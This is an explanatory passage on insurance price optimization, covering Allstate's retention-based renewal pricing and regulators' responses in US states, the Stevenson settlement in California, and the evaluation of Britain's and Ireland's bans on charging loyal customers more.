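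The factors ranged from 0.1066 to 9.3823, and the table that assigned them to customers filled 1,101 pages. If Allstate used the full range, one customer could pay 88 times as much as another who had the same premium under the old plan. Allstate told Colorado regulators that it had made the range wide to allow for future claims models. Allstate gave very few Colorado customers a factor far from 1, and none a factor above 3.

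Allstate looked up each customer's factor by "micro-segment", a combination of the customer's territory, the number of years with the previous insurer, and the sex and exact birthdate of the oldest driver. It called the choice of these four characteristics "somewhat arbitrary" because they only stood in for a policy number, which its computer systems could not use for this purpose. In Pennsylvania, all but about 1,800 of its 300,000 policyholders were the only customer in their micro-segment.

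The Consumer Federation of America's *Smoking Gun Reveals Allstate’s Illegal Auto Insurance Pricing Scheme* (2014) showed that, under Allstate's Wisconsin filing, a man in the town of Mequon born on January 12, 1968 would pay 29.5% more than an otherwise identical driver born on April 9 of that year. Allstate's explanation implies that the birthdate only identified the policy and that other things determined its price. That fairly describes where the factor came from, but a new customer who matched all four characteristics would presumably get a factor that Allstate had worked out for somebody else.

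### What Allstate maximized

Allstate told Colorado that it chose the factors to maximize retention across all its customers, measured as the number of vehicles it expected to keep insuring through the next policy period. It held total premium constant and kept each customer's change within set limits. If customer i has v vehicles, pays premium p and stays with probability q(p), the problem is roughly

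maximize the sum of vᵢ × qᵢ(pᵢ), with the sum of pᵢ fixed

The two-customer example maximized profit, whereas Allstate said it maximized retention. Both calculations depend on which customers will tolerate a price increase. With total premium fixed, any dollar Allstate doesn't collect from one customer has to come from another, and the optimizer collects it where Allstate will lose the fewest insured vehicles.

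Allstate told Georgia's regulator in its *GA DOI Filing Disapproval Response* (2019) that this process did not try to find the largest increase each policyholder would accept before leaving. That appears to be true, since nothing in the calculation raises an individual's premium to that limit. But the calculation compares customers' tolerance for increases, which California's broad definition of price optimization would cover.

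### The Maryland prices

The Markup and Consumer Reports published a joint analysis of the Maryland filing in 2020. After removing 70 policies for which they lacked census data, they found that the proposed changes fell into three groups:

| Proposed change over six months | Policies | Share | Change indicated by the new claims model | Change Allstate proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount or no change | 48,700 | 52.5% | Median cut of $150.04 | Median cut of $1.92, never more than 0.5% |
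| Small increase | 42,191 | 45.5% | Median increase of 21.8% | Up to about 5% |
| Large increase | 1,831 | 2.0% | Increase of at least $381 | 9.5% to 20% |

Everyone in the group with large increases was already paying at least $1,883.97 for six months of cover, more than twice the median of $860.49. For example, two 32-year-old men in Prince George's County paid $2,617.42 and $814.48, and the new claims model indicated an increase of about 22% for both. Allstate proposed to raise the first man's premium by 20%, or $522.45, and the second man's by 4.8%, or $39.17.

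The reporters concluded that Allstate had in effect built a "suckers list" of big spenders, but that label doesn't quite fit the customers with large increases. By Allstate's own estimate of their risk, the man with the 20% increase would have paid about 99% of his indicated premium, and the other man about 86%. Allstate would have undercharged both men, but it would still have treated them unequally by giving one a much bigger discount.

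By the same estimate, Allstate would have overcharged the 48,700 customers who were due a discount. Over the first six months, they would have paid an average of about $216 more than their indicated premiums, or more than $10.5 million in total. One customer who was paying $6,149.75, and whose indicated premium was $1,795.52, would have saved only $5.83.

Colorado's regulator asked Allstate how customers so far from their indicated rates would ever reach them. Some customers in Maryland might not have lived long enough to do so. A 45-year-old woman in Millersville was paying $1,500, while her indicated rate under Allstate's new model was $693. Even if Allstate had cut her premium by the maximum of 0.5% at every six-month renewal, she would have needed 154 renewals, or 77 years, to reach that rate. Allstate told the Colorado regulator that it made little sense to move all the way to an estimate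 that would soon change again. This is a reasonable argument for caution about a 5% discrepancy, but it is much weaker when a customer is paying more than double the indicated rate.

Allstate said the Maryland plan aimed to minimize disruption for customers. That can explain why the plan capped increases, but not why it capped discounts, since few people leave an insurer because their premium fell. The better explanation is that limiting increases costs the insurer money it has to recover, and withholding discounts recovers it from customers who have no increase to prompt them to shop around.

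### Why the big spenders?

The Markup and Consumer Reports trained a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, on 80% of the policies and tested it on the rest. Using at most three questions per policy, the tree put 99.69% of 18,544 test policies in the correct group. The tree explained less than this accuracy suggests, because one of its inputs was the difference between the indicated and current premiums. The sign of that difference is nearly enough to separate discounts from increases.

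Separating large increases from small ones was harder. The tree found 356 of the 366 large increases in the test data and wrongly added only 7 policies to that group, so current premium and the size of the indicated increase predict who would have faced a large increase. However, across the whole dataset, 200 customers met the apparent conditions for a large increase but were due to get only about 5%. Most of them were paying within $100 of the threshold.

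A tree that reproduces the outcomes doesn't show what Allstate built its model to do. Someone at Allstate may have set a higher cap for expensive policies by hand, or the objective Allstate described to Colorado could have produced the pattern without anyone deciding to target big spenders. To collect an extra $100, an insurer must raise a $2,617 premium by 3.8% but an $814 premium by 12.3%. If customers react to the percentage increase, the insurer loses fewer of them by raising the larger premium.

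Miller and Moulder's optimizer likewise raised prices on large policies when it had to hold the number of customers constant. If the same thing happened in Maryland, the bias against people with high premiums came from counting vehicles instead of dollars. The filing doesn't show whether it did, because Allstate did not publish the retention probabilities. The released data also omitted the number of drivers on each policy, so a high premium may partly reflect a large household.

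Men, customers aged 41 to 62, and people in zip codes where at least 75% of residents were not white would have been overrepresented among those facing large increases. Of the customers aged 63 or older, 70.8% were due a discount. The median discount they were due was $163.79, but the median they would have received was $1.64. The filing did not record customers' race, so the racial comparison uses the makeup of zip codes.

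The biggest limitation is that the plan never took effect in Maryland. Allstate called the reporting "inaccurate and misleading" for this reason, but raised no specific objection to the statistics. It also said it adapts its models to each state, so the Maryland thresholds may not apply elsewhere.

### Different answers from different states

Maryland rejected the plan on May 21, 2014, according to a reporter's request for the state's records (Sankin, 2019, *Allstate Rate Filing Decision Letters*). Geoffrey Cabin, the regulator who wrote the rejection letter, said Allstate was failing to limit increases in a way that treated customers with similar risks equally. He did not need a definition of price optimization to reach that conclusion. Maryland issued its general bulletin five months later, and in 2016 it approved another Allstate filing after significant changes.

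Florida's regulator told Allstate in 2014 that setting premiums by a customer's "modeled reaction to rate changes" was unfairly discriminatory. Georgia rejected a later version in 2019. Allstate withdrew its plan in Louisiana after the insurance department's chief actuary, Rich Piazza, and his colleagues refused to allow it. Piazza told The Markup that the individual variables bothered him less than using a customer's probability of leaving to decide on a rate increase.

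Utah and Colorado said they had made Allstate remove its retention models. This was possible because the models are separate from CGR, as Allstate (2015) insisted in a letter to Louisiana. CGR attaches a new factor to an old rating plan, while the retention models help choose that factor. A state can therefore let an insurer update its risk estimates gradually without letting it choose which customers get the increase based on how likely each one is to stay.

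Other states allowed the retention models. The Markup found them in current Allstate plans in at least ten states: Arizona, Arkansas, Illinois, Iowa, Michigan, Missouri, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Tennessee and Wisconsin. Only Arkansas would explain why. A spokesman said its law banned discrimination only when insurers grouped customers partly by race, colour, creed or national origin. Missouri had issued its own bulletin against price optimization four years before The Markup's findings.

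Some regulators may not have known what they were approving. New Mexico accepted an Allstate filing without review, as it normally does, and could not say whether the company was using a retention model there. In 2016 Allstate told Ohio that it used retention models in 23 states, including Nevada and West Virginia. Nevada officials said that, as far as they knew, Allstate had never had one in their state, and West Virginia officials found no record of one. Allstate maintained that its plans in both states included them.

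States also had trouble learning from one another. Maryland's public database labelled the rejected filing "withdrawn" instead of "disapproved". The regulator's spokesman said Allstate had withdrawn it only after receiving the rejection, and he could not explain the label. When Louisiana asked in 2015 whether any state had rejected CGR, Allstate replied none had. Louisiana's regulators could not have found the rejection in the database, and The Markup had to ask Maryland twice for the letter.

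By 2019 Allstate had replaced CGR in some states with Table Assignment Number (TAN), which also adjusted current premiums towards those of a new claims model. It had proposed CGR or TAN in at least 39 states within a decade. Allstate now told Georgia that TAN was "clearly NOT price optimization". This gives some support to Heller's suspicion that insurers had merely changed their vocabulary, although Allstate used the term broadly in 2011, to cover underwriting information and discounts as well.

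### Allstate's defence

Allstate told Georgia that it would use only variables that state law permitted and would never raise a customer's premium unless the claims model justified an increase. It said it would leave its overall profit target unchanged and earn more only by attracting and keeping more customers. It also said that under the proposed plan, 98% of new customers would pay less than before, and no existing customer's premium would rise by more than 5%.

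Supporters of the company also argued that CGR was a disciplined version of ordinary actuarial judgment. Irene Bass, a former president of the Casualty Actuarial Society, concluded in a report for Allstate that CGR lacked key characteristics of price optimization. Hunter (2016), in *CFA’s Hunter Reacts in Actuarial Battle*, replied that her analysis was not independent and that factors designed to optimize retention are not based on risk. He also questioned the assumption that insurers' filed rate indications are accurate. Allstate's argument depends on this assumption, since the company reasoned that if its old and new claims models are both sound, any premium between their two estimates is sound too.

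That reasoning would justify a very wide range of premiums when the models disagree widely. For the customer paying $6,149.75, any premium from about $1,800 to $6,150 would count as actuarially sound. The NAIC's white paper later accepted such in-between premiums if the insurer chose them for cost-related reasons. Allstate's Maryland plan stayed almost entirely within such ranges, but a retention model helped determine where in the range each customer's premium fell.

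The promise never to raise premiums without justification has a similar weakness. Allstate told Michigan that CGR could not raise a premium above its indicated level. But more than half of customers in Maryland were already paying more than that level, and CGR would have kept them above it.

Revenue neutrality, where increases and decreases cancel out, doesn't rule out unfair discrimination either. Charging one of two equally risky customers $100 more and the other $100 less is revenue neutral. Many of Allstate's filings showed an overall change of zero, but the Maryland proposal would have raised more money from existing customers. The 48,700 customers due a discount would have saved an average of $2.46, or about $120,000 in total. The 1,831 customers with large increases would each have paid at least 9.5% more on a premium of at least $1,883.97, for a total of more than $327,000 before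 counting the small increases. Allstate may have combined the transition with a general rate increase, but that would make it even harder to argue that it withheld discounts to pay for smaller increases.

The remaining claim concerns permitted variables. For Georgia, Allstate began with variables from its approved rating plan and used the lasso, a statistical method, to discard those that did little to predict retention. It also gave the model two inputs from outside the plan, the customer's current premium and the proposed change. One of these, current premium, was the best predictor of a large increase in Maryland. The Maryland renewal model had gone further. The inputs Allstate listed for it included the number of times a customer had renewed, the payment method and the last three premium changes.

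### How a permitted variable restores optimized prices

Suppose Allstate had used only approved variables. The two-customer example shows how much that would constrain an insurer. The insurer's best prices in that example were 580 and 850 with full knowledge of elasticity, and 657 for both customers under a ban on separate prices.

Now suppose that the insurer may not measure elasticity but may use age, and that age correctly identifies a customer's type 80% of the time. Half of all customers are loyal. Among those who look loyal, 80% are, and the other 20% are shoppers. Each extra unit of margin lowers the renewal probability by 0.001 for a loyal customer and 0.0025 for a shopper, so the average for this group is

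0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.0025 = 0.0013

Expected profit per customer at margin m is 0.9m − 0.0013m², which peaks at a margin of 346 and a price of 746. For customers who look like shoppers, the average coefficient is 0.0022 instead of 0.0013, and the best price is 605. A variable that doesn't directly measure elasticity therefore restores a price gap of 142 between the two groups, about half the original 270.

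These prices are for an insurer that wants to keep some customers of both types. At 746, a shopper who looks loyal still has a 3.5% chance of renewing. The insurer would do slightly better to give up on keeping those shoppers and charge everyone who looks loyal 850.

| | One price | Proxy, keeping both types | Proxy, writing off shoppers who look loyal | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price for customers who look loyal | 657 | 746 | 850 | 850 |
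| Price for customers who look like shoppers | 657 | 605 | 605 | 580 |
| Expected profit per pair of customers | 231.4 | 247.8 | 254.0 | 283.5 |
| Share of lost profit recovered | 0% | 31% | 43% | 100% |

The proxy therefore recovers 31% to 43% of the profit lost to the ban and restores at least half of the price difference between the groups. The average difference between actual loyal customers and actual shoppers is smaller, because the insurer misidentifies some of them. If it quotes 746 to customers it identifies as loyal and 605 to those it identifies as shoppers, loyal customers are quoted 718 on average and shoppers 633, a gap of 85. Loyal customers mistaken for shoppers benefit because they are quoted the lower price.

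A single weak proxy would recover little of the insurer's lost profit. If age identified a customer's type only 60% of the time, the best prices would be 681 and 637, and the insurer would recover just 3% of that profit. But an insurer can combine many proxies. If 17 unrelated variables were each right 60% of the time, the majority would be right 80% of the time. Real rating variables overlap, so an insurer would need more than 17 or more accurate ones, and Allstate's Maryland renewal model had 38 inputs.

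The Markup compared Allstate's argument to telling a building inspector to approve a house because every brick, wire and pipe meets the code. The calculation supports the comparison, since a regulator who enforces a rule on inputs by checking variables one at a time can approve every variable and still allow prices that depend on elasticity. To prevent that, the regulator would have to compare each group's price with its cost, which is 400 for both groups in this example.

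### Stevenson v. Allstate

In California, critics accused Allstate of practicing price optimization through ordinary discounts. Andrea Stevenson, a customer for more than 25 years, sued the company in federal court in August 2015. She alleged that it charged some policyholders more than others with the same risk because they were more willing to tolerate a price increase.

The court put the case on hold in March 2016 and referred the central question to California's insurance commissioner. According to Carlton Fields' *Price Optimization Class Actions Produce First Rulings* (2016), the judge accepted that the practice Stevenson described could injure customers and make advertisements misleading, but wanted the regulator to determine whether Allstate had engaged in it. The regulator had approved Allstate's rates, which complicated the claim. In a similar case against the insurer Farmers, a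 state court read identical wording as alleging that the company had charged more than its approved rates.

In 2018, the commissioner ordered a public hearing to establish whether Allstate had used illegal price optimization, how it had done so, and how this had affected policyholders. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, joined the proceeding. In testimony filed in October 2021, Edward Cimini, an actuary at the state's insurance department, said that Allstate had given drivers with more than 39 years of experience smaller discounts than their costs justified. He considered this group unlikely to shop around.

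Allan Schwartz, Consumer Watchdog's actuary, found the same pattern in discounts for good drivers and for customers with several policies. Consumer Watchdog's *Case Update* reports his estimate that Allstate overcharged customers by $1.03 billion from 2012 to 2021. The group counted more than 4.3 million separate violations. Each could carry a penalty of $5,000 to $10,000, so Allstate theoretically faced fines of more than $20 billion.

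Allstate denied the allegations. Its spokesman said the company had never used price optimization in California because it did not consider any individual's or class's willingness to pay more than others, according to The Markup's *Newly Public Documents Allege Allstate Overcharged Loyal California Customers $1 billion*. That wording closely follows the definition in California's 2015 bulletin.

Allstate's strongest point was that its critics had already approved the rates. In *Respondents' Motion to Compel Discovery Against the California Department of Insurance*, the company's lawyers said the department and Consumer Watchdog had examined the rating plan for months before accepting it in 2012. Schwartz had spent more than 100 hours on the review. The lawyers also complained that the department had since widened its definition of price optimization to cover any method that considers elasticity,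 including a customer's likelihood of renewing. Stevenson's definition was wider still, covering any characteristic unrelated to risk.

But the earlier approval may reflect the limits of rate review more than Allstate's conduct. A reviewer can see that an insurer chose a smaller discount than its cost analysis indicated, but insurers do this for many reasons. Consumer Watchdog said it learned Allstate's reason from internal documents the company had to hand over in the legal proceedings, which showed that Allstate knew these customers were unlikely to leave. If so, Allstate had optimized its ratebook using approved factors, and an experienced actuary missed this in the first review.

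No judge or commissioner decided whether that account was correct. The parties entered mediation in early 2022, before the hearing scheduled for May, and in May 2024 the federal court approved a $25 million settlement. It covered more than 1.2 million policyholders, and Allstate admitted no wrongdoing, according to *Federal Court Approves $25 Million Class Action Settlement Regarding Allstate Auto Insurance* (2024) by Tycko & Zavareei, one of the firms that represented the customers. The settlement works out to about $21 per policyholder before legal fees. The total is 2.4% of Schwartz's estimate, but that doesn't show he was wrong, because a settlement also reflects each side's chance of losing.

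The settlement class consisted of policyholders who had paid rates above both the current and the indicated levels. This test doesn't require anyone to prove why Allstate chose a rate, but it is narrow. Almost every premium in the Maryland plan lay between the current and indicated levels, so almost no policyholders there would have qualified, not even the customer who was due a discount of more than $4,000 and would have received less than $6.

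Allstate also filed a new California rating plan without price optimization and agreed not to use any form of it for private car insurance in the state. The agreement doesn't cover its other products or other states. Allstate maintains that it never used price optimization in California, so how much the agreement changes will depend on whose definition of the term applies.

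## The British and Irish bans on charging loyal customers more

American regulators tried to stop insurers from using demand to set rates and ended up arguing about the purpose of the insurers' models. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how insurers treat customers, found similar pricing in home and motor insurance. It let insurers keep their models but has limited the prices they may charge at renewal since January 2022. Ireland introduced a looser limit six months later. Regulators in both countries collected prices from before and after their bans, so there is much better evidence on the effects of these bans than on those of the American ones.

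### What the FCA found

The FCA started its market study in October 2018. It had just found that long-standing home insurance customers generally paid much more than newer ones, and the charity Citizens Advice had complained to the competition authority about companies that penalize loyalty. According to the FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study*, insurers used complex techniques to identify customers who were likely to renew, then raised their prices every year. Six million policyholders paid high prices in 2018. They would have saved £1.2 billion in total, or £200 each, by paying the average price for their risk.

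The FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies Technical Annex* (2025) gives an example from the study in which new motor customers with a typical level of risk paid £285 on average, while those who had been with their insurer for more than five years paid £370. But insurers sometimes sold first-year policies below cost and raised the price later, according to Mondaq's (2019) summary of the interim findings, so part of the £85 gap was a discount for new customers that a ban could remove.

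Many loyal customers wrongly believed that their renewal price was competitive. Age was the main characteristic linked to how long customers stayed with their insurer. Motor customers under 45 had been with theirs for less than two years on average, and those aged 65 or over for more than four. The economics consultancy Oxera noted in *GI pricing practices market study* that a third of consumers who paid high prices showed at least one sign of vulnerability, though this figure is hard to interpret without the share among other consumers.

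### The case for letting insurers discriminate

Oxera also pointed out that the FCA had found no evidence of excessive profits. If loyal customers were overpaying by £1.2 billion a year and insurers were not keeping all of it, some of the money must have gone to other customers or to the cost of winning them.

For example, suppose a policy costs an insurer 400 a year. Half of its new customers leave after one year, and the other half stay for four years and pay 500 at each of three renewals. The insurer expects a profit of 150 from renewals for every new customer (half of 3 × 100), so competition can push the first-year price down to 250. Over four years, a loyal customer pays 1,750 and someone who switches every year pays 1,000. If insurers had to charge the same price every year, both would pay 1,600.

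In this example, the ban saves each loyal customer 150 and costs each switcher 600. A switcher buys four new policies in the time a loyal customer buys one, but there are four loyal customers for every switcher, so the total savings equal the total costs. Insurers break even with or without the ban, so it only moves money between customers.

Supporters of price discrimination argue that it aids competition, because discounts give people a reason to shop around and help insurers win customers from rivals. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Review of Differential Pricing Regulations* (2023) accepts that it can encourage competition and innovation, and can help people who could not or would not pay a uniform price. Daley, writing for the consumer group Fairer Finance, noted that cheaper prices remain available to more price-sensitive customers when people who can afford to ignore the savings pay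 more. He still wanted the FCA to stop insurers from raising prices more for existing customers who were unlikely to leave.

The FCA answered that much of this competition was wasteful. Customers spent time switching just to escape price increases, and insurers spent money replacing them. The FCA estimated that less switching would save firms £513 million to £594 million over ten years and save consumers time worth £299 million to £345 million. It also argued that insurers were competing on a first-year price that was a poor guide to what customers would pay later. It forecast that if customers could rely on that price, competition would improve and premiums would fall by a further £4.2 billion over ten years. Its original forecast was £3.7 billion, which it revised after correcting an error in its code.

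The forecast saving of £4.2 billion was to come out of insurers' revenue. The example above would produce no such saving, because insurers there already earn nothing above cost. The forecast therefore depended on the ban strengthening competition. Several firms that responded to the FCA's consultation predicted that the ban would weaken competition, because more expensive first-year policies would discourage people from shopping around.

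### Why the FCA left optimization legal

In October 2019 the FCA was still considering a ban on "margin optimisation", its term for setting an insurer's margin by how likely the customer is to renew. The law firm CMS reported that the FCA particularly objected to insurers targeting customers who knew little about pricing practices. But in September 2020 the FCA proposed a narrower rule, under which a renewing customer should pay no more than a new customer who used the same sales channel.

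The FCA had considered several other constraints. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it rejected a cap on the margin from any one customer because this would not stop price walking and might leave some people without insurance. It also decided that making insurers publish their pricing strategies or explain each increase would be disproportionate. Some respondents to its consultation later asked for caps on annual increases, but the FCA thought its other measures were sufficient.

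The final package restricts price optimization techniques, as PwC's *FCA pricing interventions shake up general insurance* (2021) described, but only indirectly. An insurer may still use a demand model to set prices for new customers, and may charge renewing customers the same. The FCA saw intense competition for new customers as a strength of the market and wanted customers who stayed to benefit from it too.

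Under the rule, a renewal price may not exceed the equivalent new business price, which is what the insurer would quote the same customer, through the same sales channel, if that customer were new. The regulator doesn't have to estimate what the customer costs to insure or establish why the insurer chose the price, both of which American regulators struggled to do with Allstate.

People who ask for a new quote are probably comparing prices. To charge the loyal customer in the two-customer example 850, the insurer would also have to quote 850 to similar people who were shopping around, and few of them would accept. The rule therefore protects loyal customers by tying their prices to those offered to people who are ready to go elsewhere. This works well only if the insurer still wants new customers of that kind. Most of the detailed rules deal with cases where it might not, or where it could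 make the comparison between new and renewal prices meaningless.

### Sales channels, old products and avoidance

The FCA's policy statement *General insurance pricing practices market study* (2021) sets out the final rules for home and motor insurance sold to consumers. The rules also apply to Gibraltar-based insurers, which sell at least a fifth of Britain's motor insurance. An insurer calculates the equivalent new business price when it prepares the renewal notice, using everything it knows about changes in the customer's risk. If its prices then fall, the customer may find a cheaper quote from the same company before the policy renews.

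Each price comparison website, chain of intermediaries and partnership scheme counts as a separate sales channel. Beyond that, insurers can define channels to suit their business, and may treat each brand or type of marketing as its own channel. The drawback is that if people who buy by phone shop around less than people who buy online, an insurer can charge phone customers a higher margin from the start and keep charging it at renewal.

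An insurer could get around the ban by charging everyone the same premium and sending new customers a gift voucher. The FCA therefore counts cashback, vouchers, free months and free add-ons as reductions in the equivalent new business price. It doesn't count toys, carbon offsets or a chance to win back the premium, because they have no definite cash value. The FCA made this distinction after an online experiment in which people found it harder to work out a policy's long-term price when the offer included cash or an equivalent.

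The rule also covers add-ons, such as legal cover, and premium finance, which is credit that lets customers pay in instalments. According to Oxera, these were the main source of profit for insurers and intermediaries, so a limit on the basic premium alone would have been easy to get around. The interest rate on premium finance at renewal may not exceed the rate for an equivalent new customer. The rule doesn't apply to breakdown cover or similar products sold on their own.

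The FCA has a different rule for products that few new customers buy, because an insurer could set a price so high that no new customer buys, then use it to justify high renewal prices. The FCA calls these products closed books. A product counts as closed if the insurer no longer offers it to new customers, or if new customers make up no more than 15% of its policies. The threshold falls to 7.5% once the product has been on sale for five years, and any product with more than 10,000 new customers a year counts as open. For a closed book, the insurer must use the new-customer price of a similar open product. If it has none, it must make sure it doesn't charge people more for having stayed longer.

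Other provisions target more deliberate avoidance:

- An insurer or intermediary may not charge a higher arrangement fee at renewal than it would charge a new customer.
- The part of the price unrelated to risk may not rise systematically with the length of time a customer has stayed.
- Firms may not transfer customers to another company mainly to raise their prices.
- Firms should not move renewing customers to a superficially different product in order to charge more.

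Insurers may charge renewing customers less than the equivalent new business price for any reason, and customers may negotiate. People who threaten to leave can therefore still pay less than people who accept the first offer. An insurer could even use a retention model to decide who gets a discount. To guard against proxies, the FCA expects insurers to notify it if they plan to use factors that correlate closely with tenure (how long a customer has stayed) in a way that could make long-standing customers pay more than new ones.

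Every year a senior manager must attest that the firm has complied and that its prices don't discriminate against long-standing customers, or explain why the firm can't attest to this. Heller proposed a similar statement for Michigan, but he wanted executives to swear that a filing contained no price optimization. The British statement is easier to check because it mostly concerns prices, and firms must also report pricing data by customer tenure and keep records of their decisions. In June 2025 the FCA began consulting on scrapping the attestation form to reduce paperwork.

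### Prices before and after

Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), economists at the FCA, examined the results in the FCA's *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. They collected data on about 10% of the policies that 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers sold between the start of 2019 and March 2024. These firms had about 80% of the home market and 57% of the motor market. The averages below are not adjusted for inflation.

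| | 2019–2021 | 2022 to March 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 | +£45.72 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 | −£0.49 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 | +£111.14 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 | +£22.71 |

In home insurance, the price gap between existing and new customers fell from £95.38 to £49.17, almost entirely because new customers paid more. Existing customers still seem to have gained, mainly by avoiding an increase. Inflation was high, and the average home policy's expected claims rose by about £45, from £92 before the rule to £138 after it. New customers' prices rose by almost exactly this amount, while existing customers' prices stayed flat. The comparison is rough because some insurers changed how they estimated claims during the period.

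In motor insurance, new customers paid £20.76 more than existing ones before the rule and £109.19 more after it. Long-standing customers cost less to insure, partly because they tend to be more experienced drivers, so Chan and colleagues count the wider gap as a success. Suppose a new customer costs £400 to insure, an existing one costs £330, and both pay £450. The insurer earns £50 from the first and £120 from the second, so the existing customer pays a loyalty penalty even though the prices are equal. Removing the penalty would mean charging the existing customer £70 less than the new one.

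The reasoning is sound, but a gap can widen for other reasons. Rising costs explain little of the widening, because expected motor claims rose by 12%, which would have taken a gap of £20.76 to only about £23. A change in the kinds of drivers looking for a new policy could explain more. Insurers' expected margins are better evidence. Before 2022, they were clearly higher for customers who had stayed longer, in both home and motor insurance, and afterwards the difference was much smaller. The earlier period was unusual because it included the Covid lockdowns, but it's hard to see how they alone could have produced this change in both markets.

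### Did the ban lower the average price?

Chan and colleagues had no group of unaffected insurers for comparison because the rule applied to everyone at once. Instead, they compared products according to how much price walking there had been before the ban. This is a version of difference-in-differences, a method that compares how outcomes change in more and less affected groups. It involved four steps:

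1. They sorted policies into groups with the same underwriter, intermediary, sales channel and type of cover.
2. Using data from 2021, they estimated how much the margin in each group rose with each additional year of tenure, allowing for customers' ages, locations and some other characteristics.
3. They tested whether prices after January 2022 changed differently in groups with more price walking.
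4. They multiplied the result by the fall in average price walking to get an effect per policy.

The equation for the third step was

price = group effect + month effect + β × (earlier price walking × after January 2022) + error

The first two terms remove fixed differences between groups and changes that affected all groups alike, such as general inflation. For motor insurance, β was −247. The published figures imply that the average price-walking measure fell by about 0.027, so each extra year of tenure added 2.7 percentage points less to the margin than before. Multiplying the two gives a saving of £6.63 per policy (95% confidence interval £0.68 to £12.59), or 1.3% of the average motor premium after the rule.

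Across 27.9 million motor policies, this comes to £185 million a year, or £1.6 billion over ten years after discounting. That central estimate is about a third lower than the FCA's forecast of £2.5 billion for motor insurance, although the forecast falls within the estimate's range of £163 million to £3.0 billion. The FCA had also expected £1.7 billion in home insurance, where Chan and colleagues found no significant effect. They suggest that competition may have been weaker there, as the ten largest insurers had about 80% of the home market, compared with 65% in motor insurance. The effect may also have been too small for their method to detect.

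Even the motor result is fragile. The estimated effect on all motor customers was negative in every alternative calculation in the FCA's technical annex, but it was no longer statistically significant when the economists added control variables, kept more of the extreme prices, or used a simpler measure of price walking. They preferred the main version because prices in more and less affected groups had followed similar trends before the ban. They also acknowledged that its margin of error was probably too narrow, because they had treated each group's estimated price walking as exact.

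The results for new motor customers alone are more puzzling. β was −614, so new customers' prices rose less in groups where price walking had been common than in groups where it had been rare. The FCA had predicted the opposite, since insurers that relied most on price walking should have had to raise their new-customer prices most. Something other than the ban may have affected these groups. For example, price comparison websites accounted for 42% of the half with more price walking but only 5% of the other half. If competition on those websites changed after 2022, β could reflect that change rather than the ban.

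Measuring a market-wide effect this way has a more basic problem. If insurers that had never price-walked took the opportunity to raise their prices when their rivals' new policies became more expensive, the other groups would look cheaper by comparison even if nobody paid less. The annex acknowledges this possibility. On the other hand, many insurers changed their pricing before January 2022, which would make the estimate too low. The evidence that price walking declined is strong, but the £1.6 billion saving is little more than a plausible estimate.

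The costs of compliance were also uncertain. Among the 11 firms that supplied figures, small firms reported spending an average of £5.0 million to implement the whole package, more than twice the FCA's forecast of £2.2 million. Large firms reported an average of £6.3 million, less than the forecast of £9.4 million. Both groups reported higher annual costs than forecast. Firms chose whether to supply figures, so those with high costs may be overrepresented.

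### How insurers responded

An insurer can still recover the income it loses to a limit on renewal prices. It can raise prices for everyone, since the rule limits the difference between new and renewal prices, not how high both can be. It can also offer less cover for the same price, or earn more from extras.

Compulsory excesses (the British term for deductibles) rose in motor insurance after the rule, which is some sign of reduced cover because a higher excess makes the same premium worse value. But excesses didn't visibly change in home insurance, and the maximum payout rose on many home policies, especially for long-standing customers. Chan and colleagues did not try to establish whether the ban caused any of these changes, and they reached no overall conclusion about quality.

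Cheap policies with less cover, often called "essentials", became much more common. The comparison website Go.Compare reported that the number of such car policies almost tripled after the ban. Chan and colleagues found no decline in the share of policies that included features such as legal or windscreen cover, but a quarter of the firms in their sample did not sell essentials policies. Household budgets were tight at the time, so insurers may simply have been meeting demand for cheaper cover.

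A less innocent explanation is that a new product comes with a new price. Chan and colleagues describe two ways an insurer could exploit this:

- **Brand cycling.** An insurer sells one brand cheaply until it has many customers, then raises that brand's price for everyone. New customers go elsewhere, but many existing ones stay. The insurer meanwhile attracts new customers with another cheap brand.
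- **Tiered pricing.** An insurer renames its existing policy "Silver" or "Gold" and launches a cheaper "Bronze" version for new customers. The existing customers keep paying the old price.

Either strategy would restore much of the old price gap between loyal customers and switchers, even though every renewal price matched the new-customer price for the same product. The closed-book rules apply to a brand once its new sales fall below a threshold, but an insurer could keep sales just above it. An insurer can also have good reasons to run several brands or tiers, so the FCA judges each case separately. Its evaluation gives no indication of how common either strategy is.

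Insurers don't seem to have recovered their lost renewal income mainly through extras. The average amount customers paid for add-ons, finance and fees, less discounts (the average total price minus the average basic premium), rose from about £47 to £49 in motor insurance and stayed close to £31 in home insurance. The average cost of financing a motor policy rose from £24.53 to £27.66, or 13%, roughly in line with premiums. These averages could hide increases for particular customers.

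### Why margins still rise with tenure

Average margins are still somewhat higher for long-standing customers, and the FCA accepts most of this difference as lawful. Some of it arises because less price-sensitive customers, who have higher margins, renew more often. Suppose an insurer signs up 100 price-sensitive customers at a 5% margin and 100 less price-sensitive customers at 20%. The average margin is 12.5%. If half of the first group and 90% of the second renew each year, the average rises to about 18% after three renewals, even though no customer's margin has changed.

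The explanation is reasonable, but it shows how much price optimization the rule allows. The insurer in this example charges the second group more from the first year because those customers care less about price. An American regulator could call that unfair discrimination if both groups cost the same to insure. Britain's pricing rule permits it as long as the insurer quotes the same prices to equivalent new customers.

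The FCA also found breaches. Most were technical errors, such as a system failing to update the price when a customer's details changed, and firms compensated the customers affected. A few firms had misunderstood the rules, but the FCA found no evidence of deliberate avoidance in these cases. It concluded that insurers had generally designed their pricing models to comply.

This is a better record than the one in the United States, where regulators often did not know which insurers were using retention models. It still depends partly on the FCA accepting firms' explanations for margins that rise the longer a customer stays. The evaluation does not report the number of breaches or of the investigations behind these conclusions. Technical errors are common, and the FCA says only that their frequency is not unreasonable.

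### Who gained

The FCA could not say which groups of people benefited from the ban. Long-standing customers gained relative to new ones, but these customers might have been vulnerable people who struggled to shop around or wealthy people who didn't bother. Those who lost cheap first-year deals might have been savvy shoppers or people on low incomes who had depended on them.

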